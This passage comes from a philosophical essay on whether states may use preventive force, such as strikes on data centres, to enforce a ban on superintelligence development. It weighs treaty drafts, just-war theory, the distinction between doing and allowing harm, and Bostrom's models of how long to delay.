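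Most treaties don't mention using force to enforce them. Scher and colleagues do so explicitly because they think a clear threat deters better, and because a treaty can't limit the use of force without mentioning it. The fifth and sixth paragraphs do limit it, since a government that had publicly named one building as its target would find it harder to justify bombing others, such as the presidential palace.

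The second paragraph is much looser. It gives any single party the right to attack without anyone's permission. The draft does have a separate procedure for disputes between members, which gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The exception for time-sensitive situations may also cover most of the cases that matter. The first paragraph justifies early action by the speed of the danger, so a nervous government could call almost any large training run time-sensitive.

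The draft calls such attacks "pre-emptive", but most would be preventive, because a party may attack when forbidden work is about to start, even if the catastrophe is far off. Developers have already exceeded the draft's training limit without disaster, so a country could break it by building a model no more dangerous than DeepSeek-R1. The second paragraph does require the work to be aimed at superintelligence, but satellite images cannot show the purpose of the work.

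The United States and China, the two states best able to carry out a strike, would also review it. The Council decides by consensus when it orders an inspection or amends the agreement. If it reviewed attacks in the same way, either country could block a finding against itself. A country outside the agreement could not lodge a complaint, because only parties may raise a concern about misuse.

### An older design for the same problem

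Just after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) that preventive war can be justified only within institutions that hold states accountable for what they say and do. Under their proposal, a state that wanted to attack would first make a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to let an impartial body review the affair afterwards. If that body found against it, the state would face sanctions.

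The same would apply to states that had argued against the attack and proved wrong. Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, explains that such states might have to pay for reconstruction or help keep the peace, while the attacker would be credited with a public service. In 2003 the United States would have had to put its evidence of Iraqi weapons to this test. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion, so the United States would presumably have paid a penalty. If they had found some, France might have had to pay because it had opposed the invasion.

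According to Banta, Buchanan allows preventive force because he thinks it can count as self-defence when the target is "wrongfully imposing a dire risk" on others, even if the harm is some way off. That description fits someone who builds a superintelligence that may kill everyone at least as well as it fits a dictator with a stock of nerve gas.

Steven Lee disputed this in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), published in *Ethics and International Affairs*, which had also published the proposal. A target of defensive force must be liable, meaning that it has lost the right not to be attacked, and Lee does not see how a state can be liable for aggression it has not begun. He adds that force is generally not a last resort until the aggression has begun. Better procedures do not make the state liable, just as weighing the evidence carefully does not justify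 a jury in convicting a man of a murder he has not yet committed.

Lee also denies that the reviewing body would be a court. It might become one over many years, but that doesn't help a state that wants to attack now. He also rejects an appeal to "supreme emergency", the idea that a threat can be so terrible that the ordinary rules give way. Michael Walzer used this idea to excuse breaches of the rules for fighting a war, not for starting one, and he had in mind a threat much worse than one dictator's weapons. Human extinction would be bad enough, so this last reply is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, though the others are as strong as before.

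Buchanan and Keohane replied in *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), maintaining that a suitable process could justify such an attack. For AI, their best reply to Lee may be that the project already wrongs people by endangering them. A man who drives blindfolded through a village is liable to be stopped before he hits anyone, for the same reason. But this reply works only if the project is already dangerous, and a half-finished data centre is closer to preparation for a dangerous act.

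Other critics doubted that states would obey. Banta reports David Luban's worry that any general permission for preventive war would license too many wars, and Richard Tuck's that the scheme could bind its members only if it came close to a world government. Buchanan thought powerful states would submit to it because they need allies and want others to believe them. Banta himself objects that Buchanan and Michael Doyle, who made a similar proposal, hardly consider what happens after the war. This objection matters less for a raid on a data centre, which would leave no country to occupy. But Banta notes that critics of proposed "precision" strikes on Iran's nuclear sites expected a messy and very violent affair.

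Set side by side, the two schemes differ most in what happens before an attack:

| | Buchanan and Keohane | Article XII of Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who may attack | A state that has a contract with a diverse group of others | Any single party |
| Grounds | A planned wrong that would cause sudden, massive violations of human rights | Credible evidence of forbidden work aimed at superintelligence |
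| Evidence beforehand | A public case before the Security Council | No hearing, only a public statement at the start or later |
| Review afterwards | An impartial body | The Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
| Penalty for a bad attack | Sanctions | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or a counter-attack |
| Penalty for wrongly opposing one | Sanctions or a share of the costs | None |
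| If the main body says no | A coalition of democracies hears the case | A party needs no approval |

The main advantage of Article XII is that it is faster. A Security Council hearing would alert the target, which could then move its chips or finish its training run early. But Scher and colleagues could borrow a good deal without losing speed. For instance, an outside panel could review strikes in place of the Council, and countries outside the agreement could have the right to complain to the panel. The coalition of democracies would be harder to borrow because China would not be in it.

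The proposed limit on training would make an impartial review easier in one respect. Because the limit is a number, 10²⁴ operations, inspectors might recover enough records to tell whether a run had passed it. But they could never establish whether the finished system would have killed anyone, whereas inspectors in Iraq could at least look for the weapons.

### States that never signed

Suppose Iceland, which has no army and threatens nobody, declines to join the ban. Its parliament votes to train a medical research model well above the agreed limit. The coalition warns it, imposes sanctions and then destroys the data centre at night, when almost nobody is there. Iceland calls the strike an act of war, though the coalition describes it as law enforcement.

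Yudkowsky's test of predictable and avoidable force does not settle whether the force is justified. Iceland had ample warning and could have complied, but a shopkeeper who knows exactly what the local gang charges can also avoid violence by paying. Iceland would also have to keep up with a limit that others might lower without asking it. Moreover, rules make force avoidable only if the people who write them want it avoided. One of Yudkowsky's readers, who lives in Russia, pointed out that some governments write laws so that everyone breaks them and the authorities can choose whom to punish.

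The number of signatures can't decide it either. If every other country agreed to divide up Iceland's fishing grounds, Iceland would still own them. A better argument is that Iceland is exposing everyone else to a danger they never accepted. A drunk pilot can be removed from his seat even if he never agreed to the aviation rules, because he is endangering his passengers without their consent. If the model really might kill everyone, Iceland's consent to the ban is likewise unnecessary.

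But on this argument it is the danger that justifies the strike, so a single state with good evidence could make the same case without a treaty. That brings the question back to self-defence. The agreement still adds something, because its members have given up what they forbid to Iceland. They cannot be using force to get ahead in AI development, as a state would be if it sabotaged its rival and kept building. And if the United States and China, which agree on little, both find the evidence alarming, it is less likely that one of them has invented it.

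The two countries might still share a bad motive, since they lead the world in AI and a freeze would let them keep most of their lead over everyone else. India has long made a similar complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets only five of its members have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty, so they broke no promise when they built theirs. Other governments tried to stop them with export controls, pressure and, in some cases, sanctions, but no coalition claimed that the treaty entitled it to bomb them.

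In his notes to the TIME article, Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only those who sign them, and that a declared plan to strike outsiders would be extraordinary. As a precedent he offered Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. As one reader objected, the raid was unlawful and no treaty authorised it. The Security Council condemned it, and Israel, unlike Iraq, did not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because Israel acted alone on its own fears, the raid is a better precedent for MAIM than for an agreed ban.

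Scher and colleagues have a better example in North Korea, which joined the treaty, left it and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions even though North Korea was no longer a party to the treaty. But the Council's authority came from the UN Charter, in which every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions. North Korea had joined the UN in 1991, so it had consented in a thin sense.

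A Security Council resolution against large training runs could bind Iceland and nearly every other country, whether or not they had signed the AI agreement. The draft mentions an appeal to the Council as one thing to try before using force, but does not require its approval, presumably because Russia or another permanent member could veto it. States have acted without the Council's approval before, as NATO did in Kosovo, which The American Interest attributes partly to the Council's failure to act in Bosnia and Rwanda. Buchanan and Keohane, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, later examined whether the Council is a legitimate body to decide on force at all. A veto is a poor guide to whether an attack is right, but a coalition that bypasses the Council is again relying on its own judgement and should not claim the Council's authority.

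Even full authority over North Korea would not extend to everyone a strike there would endanger. South Koreans would be the most likely victims of retaliation, yet under Article XII any party could order the attack without asking South Korea's government. The nurse in Kenya is in a similar position. Her government might join and so accept some risk on her behalf, but it would have no seat on the Council at first and no vote on whether to take that risk.

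### Whether the powerful would keep to it

Some critics accept Yudkowsky's case against individual violence but think treaties would fail too. One of them replied in 2026 that powerful states ignore international law whenever it suits them. Ukraine gave up its nuclear warheads in 1994 in return for written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it anyway. North Korea signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later built nuclear weapons.

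The critic also thinks that states have a temptation to cheat with AI that they don't have with nuclear war. Neither Washington nor Moscow expected to win a nuclear exchange, but many people believe that whoever gets superintelligence first will win outright. Chips are also harder to control than uranium, since a determined government could spread its training across thousands of ordinary servers. In that case a ban would stop the careful developers while the worst ones carried on. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned such weapons, and Western intelligence missed it for most of that time.

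One commenter who defended the treaty idea noted that North Korea badly wanted the bomb but didn't test one until 21 years after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that treaty seems to have achieved something. He added that governments would have done far more about the war in Ukraine if they had thought it would end the human race. He also doubted that scattered servers could do the work of a data centre, and suspected that even 1 percent of the world's ordinary processors would be hard to hide. Another commenter observed that many domestic laws also go unenforced, yet nobody concludes that the whole legal system is a fiction.

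The commenters have the stronger argument about delay, since a ban that holds for twenty years is worth having even if it then fails. The critic's doubts about enforcement are a more serious objection, because Yudkowsky's case depends on force that everyone can foresee. If the coalition would bomb Iceland but not Russia, large states would learn that they could ignore the ban, and force that was supposed to apply to every state would be used only against small ones.

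One commenter saw the United States as a more immediate obstacle. He thought its government and leading companies had already decided to race and believed they were winning. If he is right and the United States never signs, there will be no agreed ban to enforce.

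## The view that coercive stopping imposes risk and loss on others

Hendrycks, Khoja and Yudkowsky all begin with the danger that an AI project creates, but some of their critics first consider the people whom an attempt to stop it would endanger.

One critic, responding to Yudkowsky's TIME article in an online forum, imagined Uganda building an AI to find a cure for a disease that plagued the country. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, foreign governments with which Uganda had signed no treaty would order it to stop, and would bomb it if it carried on. The governments might try to make it up to the Ugandans, but the critic would still think their actions wrong.

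The critic also imagined Xi Jinping coming to fear AI and threatening to bomb Silicon Valley's data centres unless the United States dismantled OpenAI within six months. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply at under 1 percent. If it refused, the ultimatum would add a danger of nuclear war without reducing the danger from AI. The critic granted that the proposal might make sense for someone as sure of doom as Yudkowsky, but was writing for readers who thought doom much less likely.

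The Ugandan case contains two complaints, one about the bombs and one about the lost cure. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. If A abstains, the danger that other projects pose to everyone stays where the people running those projects have put it.
2. If B attacks a project, it creates a danger of war that would not otherwise exist.
3. That danger falls on people in the rival's country, in B itself and in third countries such as Kenya, and hardly any of them agreed to it.
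4. B also takes away whatever good the project would have done them.
5. Creating a danger or taking away a benefit needs a stronger justification than leaving people as they were.
6. B therefore needs a stronger justification than A, even if both do equally well at preventing a catastrophe.

If the argument works, coercive stopping is an imposition, but it may still be justified. A fire engine driver who goes through a red light imposes a risk on everyone at the junction, and is usually right to do so. Someone who favours attacking AI projects could accept all six steps and reply that B has the stronger justification it needs.

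The first step is too lenient on A if A helped start the race, for instance by publishing the methods its rivals now use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses a woman who poisoned a teapot in the morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it that afternoon. If she could instead save five strangers from drowning, it seems that she must give the warning, though she should normally save five people rather than one. But if she could deliver the warning only by driving over an unconscious man on a mountain road, she may not do so, even to save five people who are about to drink the tea. Similarly, A may owe the world more than a halt, but that would not entitle it to endanger people who had no part in the race.

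### Starting a flood to stop a fire

The fifth step rests on the distinction between doing and allowing. In *Killing and Letting Die*, the philosopher Philippa Foot distinguishes between starting or sustaining a sequence of events that leads to a death and only letting it run. In one of her examples, rescuers are driving to save five people from the tide and have no time to help a sixth person who is in trouble elsewhere. In another, the sixth person is stuck on the narrow road ahead, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. Although five people live and one dies in both cases, Foot thinks the rescuers may let the sixth person die in the first but may not run him over in the second.

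She explains this by appeal to rights. People have a right against interference and sometimes a right to others' help, and it usually takes more to override the right against interference. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, also defends the distinction by appeal to rights, arguing that if others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his body would in effect belong to the community and not to him.

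On this view, A leaves the nurse where she was, while B drives towards her. Foot thinks it would be wrong to put out a deadly fire by causing a flood, even if the flood would kill fewer people, though someone may steer an existing flood away from a crowded place towards an emptier one. A war over a data centre would be a new disaster, like the flood that puts out the fire, rather than an AI catastrophe that B had steered somewhere less crowded.

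B might reply that the rival would start the war by retaliating. The rival might deserve most of the blame, but B would still have put other people in danger. Similarly, someone who slaps a man in a crowded bar, knowing that he is armed and short-tempered, endangers the other drinkers, even though the man is mostly to blame if he opens fire. Any competent plan for a strike would include an estimate of the chance of retaliation, so B could hardly claim to be surprised by it.

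A more important difference is that B creates only a chance of war, whereas Foot's rescuers would certainly kill the man on the road. Almost everything people do creates some chance of harm. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that even a trip to the shops will start chains of events that kill people in the distant future. If doing harm is especially hard to justify, we should apparently all stay as still as possible. Charlotte Franziska Unruh answers that the special objection to doing harm applies only if an act raises someone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. Nobody can foresee whether driving to the shops makes a stranger in the year 2300 more or less safe, so the objection does not apply to the drive.

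This answer could help B. If the rival's project was dangerous enough, disabling it may lower the nurse's total risk even with the added chance of war, in which case B has not worsened her prospects. But it may not lower the total risk to a night guard at the data centre. B would have to show that it had raised nobody's total risk, which is much harder than showing that it had lowered the average.

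Some philosophers think the distinction between doing and allowing matters little. Jeff McMahan helped refine it in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), but he ended up partly sceptical. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the whole life that the act would save. If he is right to doubt it, B and A differ only in the consequences of what they do.

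Even a firm believer in the distinction can allow exceptions. Foot accepts that an emergency can override a right against interference, and mentions Elizabeth Anscombe's example of destroying someone's house to stop a fire from spreading. The example involves only property, and Foot is far stricter about lives. But she does not discuss a fire that might kill everyone, and few people would rule out imposing even a very small risk on a bystander to put it out.

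### The blocked ambulance

The fourth step concerns benefits. Declining to drive an ambulance is different from parking a lorry across its path, even if the patient dies either way. Critics of coercive stopping compare A to the person who declines to drive and B to the person who blocks the ambulance.

In McMahan's best-known cases, a person jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. If the jumper's enemy pulls the net away, he kills her. If the firefighter moves it to another building, where it will catch two people, he seems only to let her die. Fiona Woollard explains in her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* that McMahan thinks removing a protection counts as allowing harm only if the remover provided it himself and it either depends on his continued help or has not yet begun to work.

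Woollard gives both men the same motive to rule out the possibility that people judge the enemy more harshly just because he is malicious. Each moves a net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped in a building nearby. The man who moves his own net has merely refused to let the jumper use it, but the man who moves the jumper's net has harmed the jumper, however much he loves Violet.

Philosophers still disagree about how to classify such cases. Hanser (1999), in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, puts them in a separate category. He thinks preventing a rescue is a way of doing harm and infringes the victim's right against interference, but is morally equivalent to letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers it worse when the person who blocks the thing the victim needs doesn't own it. Woollard has since developed a fuller theory,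 though a review of her book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), argues that the theory seems unable to account for some clear cases of doing harm.

Ownership matters in most of these theories, which favours A. A may withdraw its own project, much as the firefighter may take back his own net. B can't appeal to ownership, because the project it disables belongs to someone else. But the project doesn't belong to the nurse either, so if the rival had cancelled it because of its cost, she could not have complained that anyone had robbed her of a vaccine. Her complaint against B is that it stopped somebody who might have helped her. That is a real complaint, but a weaker one than the jumper has against the man who takes her net.

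An ambulance crew also knows roughly what it can do for the patient, whereas nobody knows whether the rival's AI system would produce a malaria vaccine, or whether the rival would share it. This uncertainty makes the loss smaller, but it is still the same kind of loss. A man who blocks a van with a one in ten chance of carrying insulin still needs an excuse. If the rival only wanted to dominate other countries and would have kept its medicines to itself, though, B has taken very little from anyone in Kenya.

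Stopping a rival may also delay a benefit rather than prevent it. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If another project found the vaccine a year after the rival would have, that year's victims would bear the loss, and everyone after them would still get the vaccine.

How long the delay lasts depends partly on the method. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that when a front-runner pauses alone, its pause ends once a competitor catches up. Under a tightly enforced worldwide ban, nobody could catch up, and he worries that the ban would become permanent. So when A abstains, another ambulance can still make the trip. When B disables one project, the length of the delay depends on how many others are running and whether B means to stop them too.

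The most important difference is that this ambulance might kill people on the way. If its brakes have failed and its route runs through a crowded market, anyone may stop it, even with a patient inside. Similarly, Foot's rescuers have no right to drive over the man on the road, so the five people in the water have no right to be rescued that way, and someone who blocked the jeep to protect him would not wrong the five. Likewise, if the rival could find the vaccine only by risking other people's lives when it had no right to, the nurse has no claim to the vaccine.

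This is the best answer to the complaint about forgone benefits, and it would also apply to the Ugandans if their medical AI endangered the world. But imposing a risk on others is sometimes acceptable. We let ambulances drive, even though they put pedestrians at some risk, because the risk is small and the patients need them. And in Foot's story, the man on the road gains nothing from the rescue, whereas superintelligence might cure the nurse or kill her. Whether the rival may take the risk therefore depends partly on how much the nurse stands to gain.

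### How large the benefits might be

Bostrom has estimated the loss from delay in two very different ways. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counts the people who could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars, and he supposes that ten billion people could live around each. On those figures, the loss is more than ten trillion possible lives for every second of delay. If simulated people on vast computers count too, the loss is around 10²⁹ lives a second.

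Bostrom concludes that a long delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction, even though the loss from delay looks like an overwhelming reason never to slow anything down. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so by this reckoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

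The result assumes that possible people count as much as actual ones, that the far future matters as much as the present, and that humanity can settle space. Even if one accepts all of this, the result doesn't help the critics of coercive stopping, because B has taken nothing from a person who might have been born near a distant star. But it doesn't justify B in starting wars either, since a nuclear war might also end humanity's chances of settling space.

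The complaint about forgone benefits depends on people who already exist losing those benefits, and Bostrom's 2026 paper is about such people. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. His reason is that about 170,000 people already die every day, or some 62 million a year.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine would stop ageing, and everyone's yearly risk of death would be that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*)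 × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

Nearly all of this comes from the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the average would be 60 years and the limit would be 33 percent by the same calculation. The comparison with never building superintelligence is also wrong for most sabotage, which would delay a project by months or years.

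Bostrom's next model does cover delay. It gives the average person's remaining years, if the launch happens after *t* years, as

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part is the time people can expect to live while they wait. The second is their chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Here m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r is how fast safety research lowers that chance. For a delay of two years, the formula gives these changes in life expectancy:

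| Chance that a launch today kills everyone | If safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year | If the risk stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 50 years lost | 63 years lost |
| 20 percent | 2 years lost | 53 years lost |
| 50 percent | 94 years gained | 32 years lost |

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the same formula gives a best wait of about nine years when the starting risk is 50 percent and about eight months when it is 20 percent. If the starting risk is below roughly 19 percent, people now alive would do best with no wait.

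The right-hand column weakens the case for sabotage, because a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to make the system safer. Researchers may well do so during a pause that their own government has chosen. A rival that is rebuilding in secret after an attack, and expects another, has strong reasons to spend its money on concealment and speed instead. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of AGI exists, when researchers can study the real thing. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years. B would want to strike before that point, when, by Bostrom's account, a delay does less to improve safety.

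The results also depend on other assumptions, and none of the models includes a war. Few people would accept a coin flip between dying and doubling their remaining years, and allowing for that caution makes longer waits look better. So does discounting the future at a few percent a year, at least if life after superintelligence is no better than life now. Earlier dates look better if life after superintelligence would be much better, or if the worst-off people count for more.

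The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for hurrying "abhorrent" in present circumstances, even though he is 58 and so, on Bostrom's model, has more to gain from speed than most readers. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who seems to be Bostrom says he would not defend a focus on existing people as the correct view overall, only as one part of a more plausible one. That is reasonable, but it means his figures cannot settle what B may do. They show that the forgone benefits might be enormous, and that people would have good reasons to disagree about them. The nurse, if she is young and healthy, might prefer to wait ten years for a safer system, but her patient with cancer will not live that long.

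### Consent and compensation

Bostrom compares AI development to surgery, but a surgeon gets the patient's consent first. Nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they want AI to be developed, or whether they want B to sabotage it. B's own citizens can vote, but they will not know about the sabotage if it is covert.

If every risk required everyone's consent, nobody could drive a car. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a more workable rule. People have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. A pedestrian accepts the risk from other people's cars because she also rides buses and gets her food by lorry, and because the rules protect her as much as anyone.

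The rival's project would probably fail this test. Bostrom's figures might show that it benefits the nurse, but she has no say in how it is run and no guaranteed share of what it produces. B also fails if it sabotages the project to protect its own lead. An agreed ban that also binds the countries enforcing it comes closer to passing, and would come closer still if Kenya had a vote and the members spent some of what they saved on malaria research.

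Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who thought that states should do very little, asks in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why we forbid people to harm others instead of letting them do it and pay for the damage. Part of his answer is fear. If strangers could break your arm as long as they paid you afterwards, you would worry about it happening, and nobody would compensate you for the worry if it never did. The same is true of a risk of war, and nobody can compensate the people a war kills.

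Nozick also thinks that we sometimes owe compensation to the people we restrain. If we forbid an epileptic to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel, we make his life harder for our own safety by denying him something almost everyone does, so we should compensate him, perhaps by paying for his taxis. But he thinks we owe nothing to a man we stop from playing Russian roulette on unwilling people, or from using an exceptionally dangerous manufacturing process, because hardly anyone's ordinary life depends on those activities.

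An attempt to build superintelligence looks more like the manufacturing process, so on Nozick's view B would owe the rival little for stopping it. An ordinary medical model looks more like driving. If outsiders stop Uganda from training one because its chips might also serve a more dangerous purpose, they should at least give Ugandans access to a comparable model or fund the research another way. The forum critic is right that such compensation would not excuse the bombing, but it would answer much of the complaint about the lost cure, and advocates of a ban could promise it in advance.

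Nozick used this argument mainly to explain how a state could forbid people to enforce their own rights privately. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he thought private enforcers put everyone around them at great risk of open conflict, or at least in fear of it. A state that bombs data centres on its own judgement is a private enforcer. So although Nozick would let someone stop the rival's project, he also gives the nurse a reason to want B restrained.

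### When the developer imposed the risk first

B's defenders can fairly object that the critics' argument treats B as introducing danger where there was none. If the rival's system might kill everyone, the rival has already put the nurse in danger without asking her. Foot thinks that we may not knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while making a substance that would save many others, even if the poisoning is only a side effect. A laboratory that risks everyone's lives to cure diseases is doing something similar. So B can say that it is defending the nurse and doesn't need her permission, just as a passer-by doesn't need a crowd's permission to tackle a man firing into it.

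But defending some people can endanger others. Imagine the gunman is in a bell tower, firing at people in the square below. The passer-by has a grenade launcher and can certainly stop him, but the explosion may bring the tower down on a school behind it, where the children are out of the gunman's range. The gunman deserves all the blame for the shooting. Still, if the tower is quite likely to fall, most people would say the passer-by must not fire, because saving the people in the square would endanger children who were otherwise safe.

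Suppose instead that the children are in the square, and the gunman is already shooting at them. If the passer-by fires, each child's chance of dying falls from, say, 30 percent to 10 percent, though the rubble may kill a few who would have escaped the bullets. The passer-by imposes a risk on the children in both cases, but firing is much easier to defend in this one. Only here can he give their parents a good justification, which is that he improved every child's chance of survival.

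If an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, then everyone, including the nurse, is in the square. If the rival's success would only change which great power dominates the others, she may well be in the school. The fear of losing control is therefore a morally stronger reason for force than the fear of a rival's dominance.

People threatened by the same catastrophe can face different risks from an attempt to prevent it. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger Seoul and Lima equally, but a strike on North Korea would endanger Seoul far more. A man of 85 in Seoul gains little if B prevents a catastrophe that is twenty years away, and he could die this year in the war that follows the strike. The strike may therefore raise his total risk even if it lowers the average for everybody else. Someone who adds up lives would accept that, but Foot probably would not, and on Unruh's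 approach B would still have to answer the special objection to doing harm in his case.

The passer-by can also see the gunman and hear the shots, whereas B has to estimate how dangerous an unfinished project is, and B may be competing with the people it accuses. If B overestimates the danger, it may put the nurse at greater risk than the project did, while believing that it has protected her.

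## Just-war criteria for preventive force, applied to an AI project

B's trouble in judging an unfinished project is an old problem. Governments have often gone to war over what a neighbour might do later, and some misjudged the neighbour. Lawyers and philosophers have therefore tried to work out how much a state must know, and how close the danger must be, before it may strike first.

### The traditional position

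In December 1837 a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River and seized the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was carrying supplies to Canadian rebels. The raiders set it alight and sent it towards the falls, and at least one American died. Britain called the raid self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, answered that Britain would have to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers call this the Caroline formula, and many still treat it as the test for striking before an attack arrives. A state that has six months to decide whether to strike a rival's data centre fails this test because it has time to deliberate.

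Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has acted. Taken literally, Article 51 would require a country to wait even while an enemy army drove towards its border. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, reports that lawyers disagree only about such imminent attacks, and that the illegality of preventive war is uncontroversial. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, disputes this because Article 51 grants one exception to the ban without stating that it is the only one. But a general ban doesn't need to list everything it forbids, and Dipert doesn't call preventive war clearly legal.

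Michael Walzer thought the Caroline formula too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a state may strike first if its enemy plainly intends to injure it, the enemy is actively preparing to do so, and waiting would greatly magnify the risk. His main example was the war of June 1967, which Israel began after Egypt had moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. He did not think a state could strike merely because its rival was growing stronger.

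A rival close to intelligence recursion could meet the last two parts of Walzer's test. Buying chips and hiring staff are preparation of a sort, and if the first state to finish could disarm all the others, waiting would be very dangerous. But B would also have to show that A meant to injure somebody.

### Would permission to strike early cause more wars?

In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban explains the worry Banta reported, that a general permission would license too many wars. He supposes that most states usually followed a rule that let them attack a rival before it grew too strong. India and Pakistan could each claim a right to attack the other, and so could Ethiopia and Eritrea. Leaders would have to guess what another government will want years from now, which that government may not know itself. The rule would also make rivals more dangerous to each other, since each would have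 to fear the other's first strike and could cite that fear as its reason to strike. Luban thinks all of this would happen even if every leader were honest.

Luban allows one exception, for rogue states. By 1936 Hitler had glorified violence for years, had practised it at home, and was building an army to practise it abroad. Luban argues that a state with a record like that is so likely to attack that the date hardly matters. Only the state in danger may use the exception, so Iran or Israel might have had a case against Saddam Hussein, but the United States did not. The danger must also be to people's lives and homeland. If a threat to prosperity were enough, Japan could have justified Pearl Harbor, because the US Navy could cut off the raw materials Japan's economy depended on. This restriction rules out bombing a rival's data centre just because AI might make the rival much richer.

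Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, thinks Luban underestimates the danger of mutual fear. When states generally refrain from striking first, each is safer waiting and knows that the others are too. A state that announces preventive attacks gives its rivals a reason to attack first. Shue would make an exception only for what he calls predators, states that will attack as soon as they can, whatever anyone else does. Warning a predator gives it no new reason to attack, though it may become desperate and do something worse than it had planned. In 2005 Shue knew of no government that was a predator towards the United States. He also reads Luban as largely defending the Bush administration, which is a little unfair, because Luban's exception does not cover its war in Iraq.

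A threat of preventive attack must also be clear about whom it covers. A government that cannot tell whether it is a target has a reason to prepare for the worst, though Shue accepts that vagueness can help deterrence, since a rival unsure of what would trigger an attack may be more cautious. This counts against the vague warnings that Hendrycks and Khoja would tolerate. Capability is also a poor basis for choosing targets. After the invasion of Iraq, the American official John Bolton defended it partly by saying that Saddam had kept "a coterie" of nuclear scientists. Shue guessed that at least half the world's governments had one. Many governments now likewise employ people who understand how to train large AI models.

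A is unlikely to be a predator in Shue's sense, because it is responding to what others do. It may be hurrying mainly because it expects B or someone else to finish first, and a threat from B could make it hurry more.

Dipert challenges the prediction that permission to strike early would lead to more wars. He ran computer simulations of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of repeated conflict in which two players choose each round whether to attack or hold back, and tested dozens of strategies over thousands of rounds. Some players used tit for tat, answering an attack with an attack, but also attacked or ceased fire at random a few times. Others sometimes struck first when the opponent was about to attack within the next round or two, but also acted on false alarms, at rates from 1 to 20 percent. The preventive strategies often did better, and with some settings total destruction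 was lower than under comparable strategies of retaliation. Total destruction increased when the rate of false alarms rose much above 10 percent.

These results are a fair reply to anyone who thinks it obvious that preventive force always makes things worse, but they don't help B much. Dipert's players know what their opponents will do next, apart from a fixed rate of error. B has never seen an intelligence recursion, so it has no record for estimating how often it is wrong. Dipert asks real governments to check how reliable the same sources have been before, which B can't do for recursion. The 10 percent limit also moved a great deal when the assumed gains and losses changed, and a mistaken attack in a simulation is only one round among thousands.

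His other argument, which needs no simulation, is that if a state promised never to strike first, its enemies could safely build devastating weapons right up to the day they used them. This is a serious drawback of a strict rule, but it may be worth accepting with AI, because a rule that protects a project from B's bombers may also persuade its owners that it is safe to slow down.

### What the target must already have done

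The Oxford philosopher David Rodin distrusts long-range predictions on both sides of this dispute. In an interview with Gildea in *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, he starts from each person's right not to be killed, and holds that someone may use deadly force in self-defence only against a person responsible for a wrongful threat. Rodin imagines that he is having an affair with the wife of a violently jealous man, who is going through some papers and is about to find a letter that reveals it. Even if Rodin were almost certain that the man would then try to kill him, he would not be justified in killing the man first, because the man has so far only read some papers.

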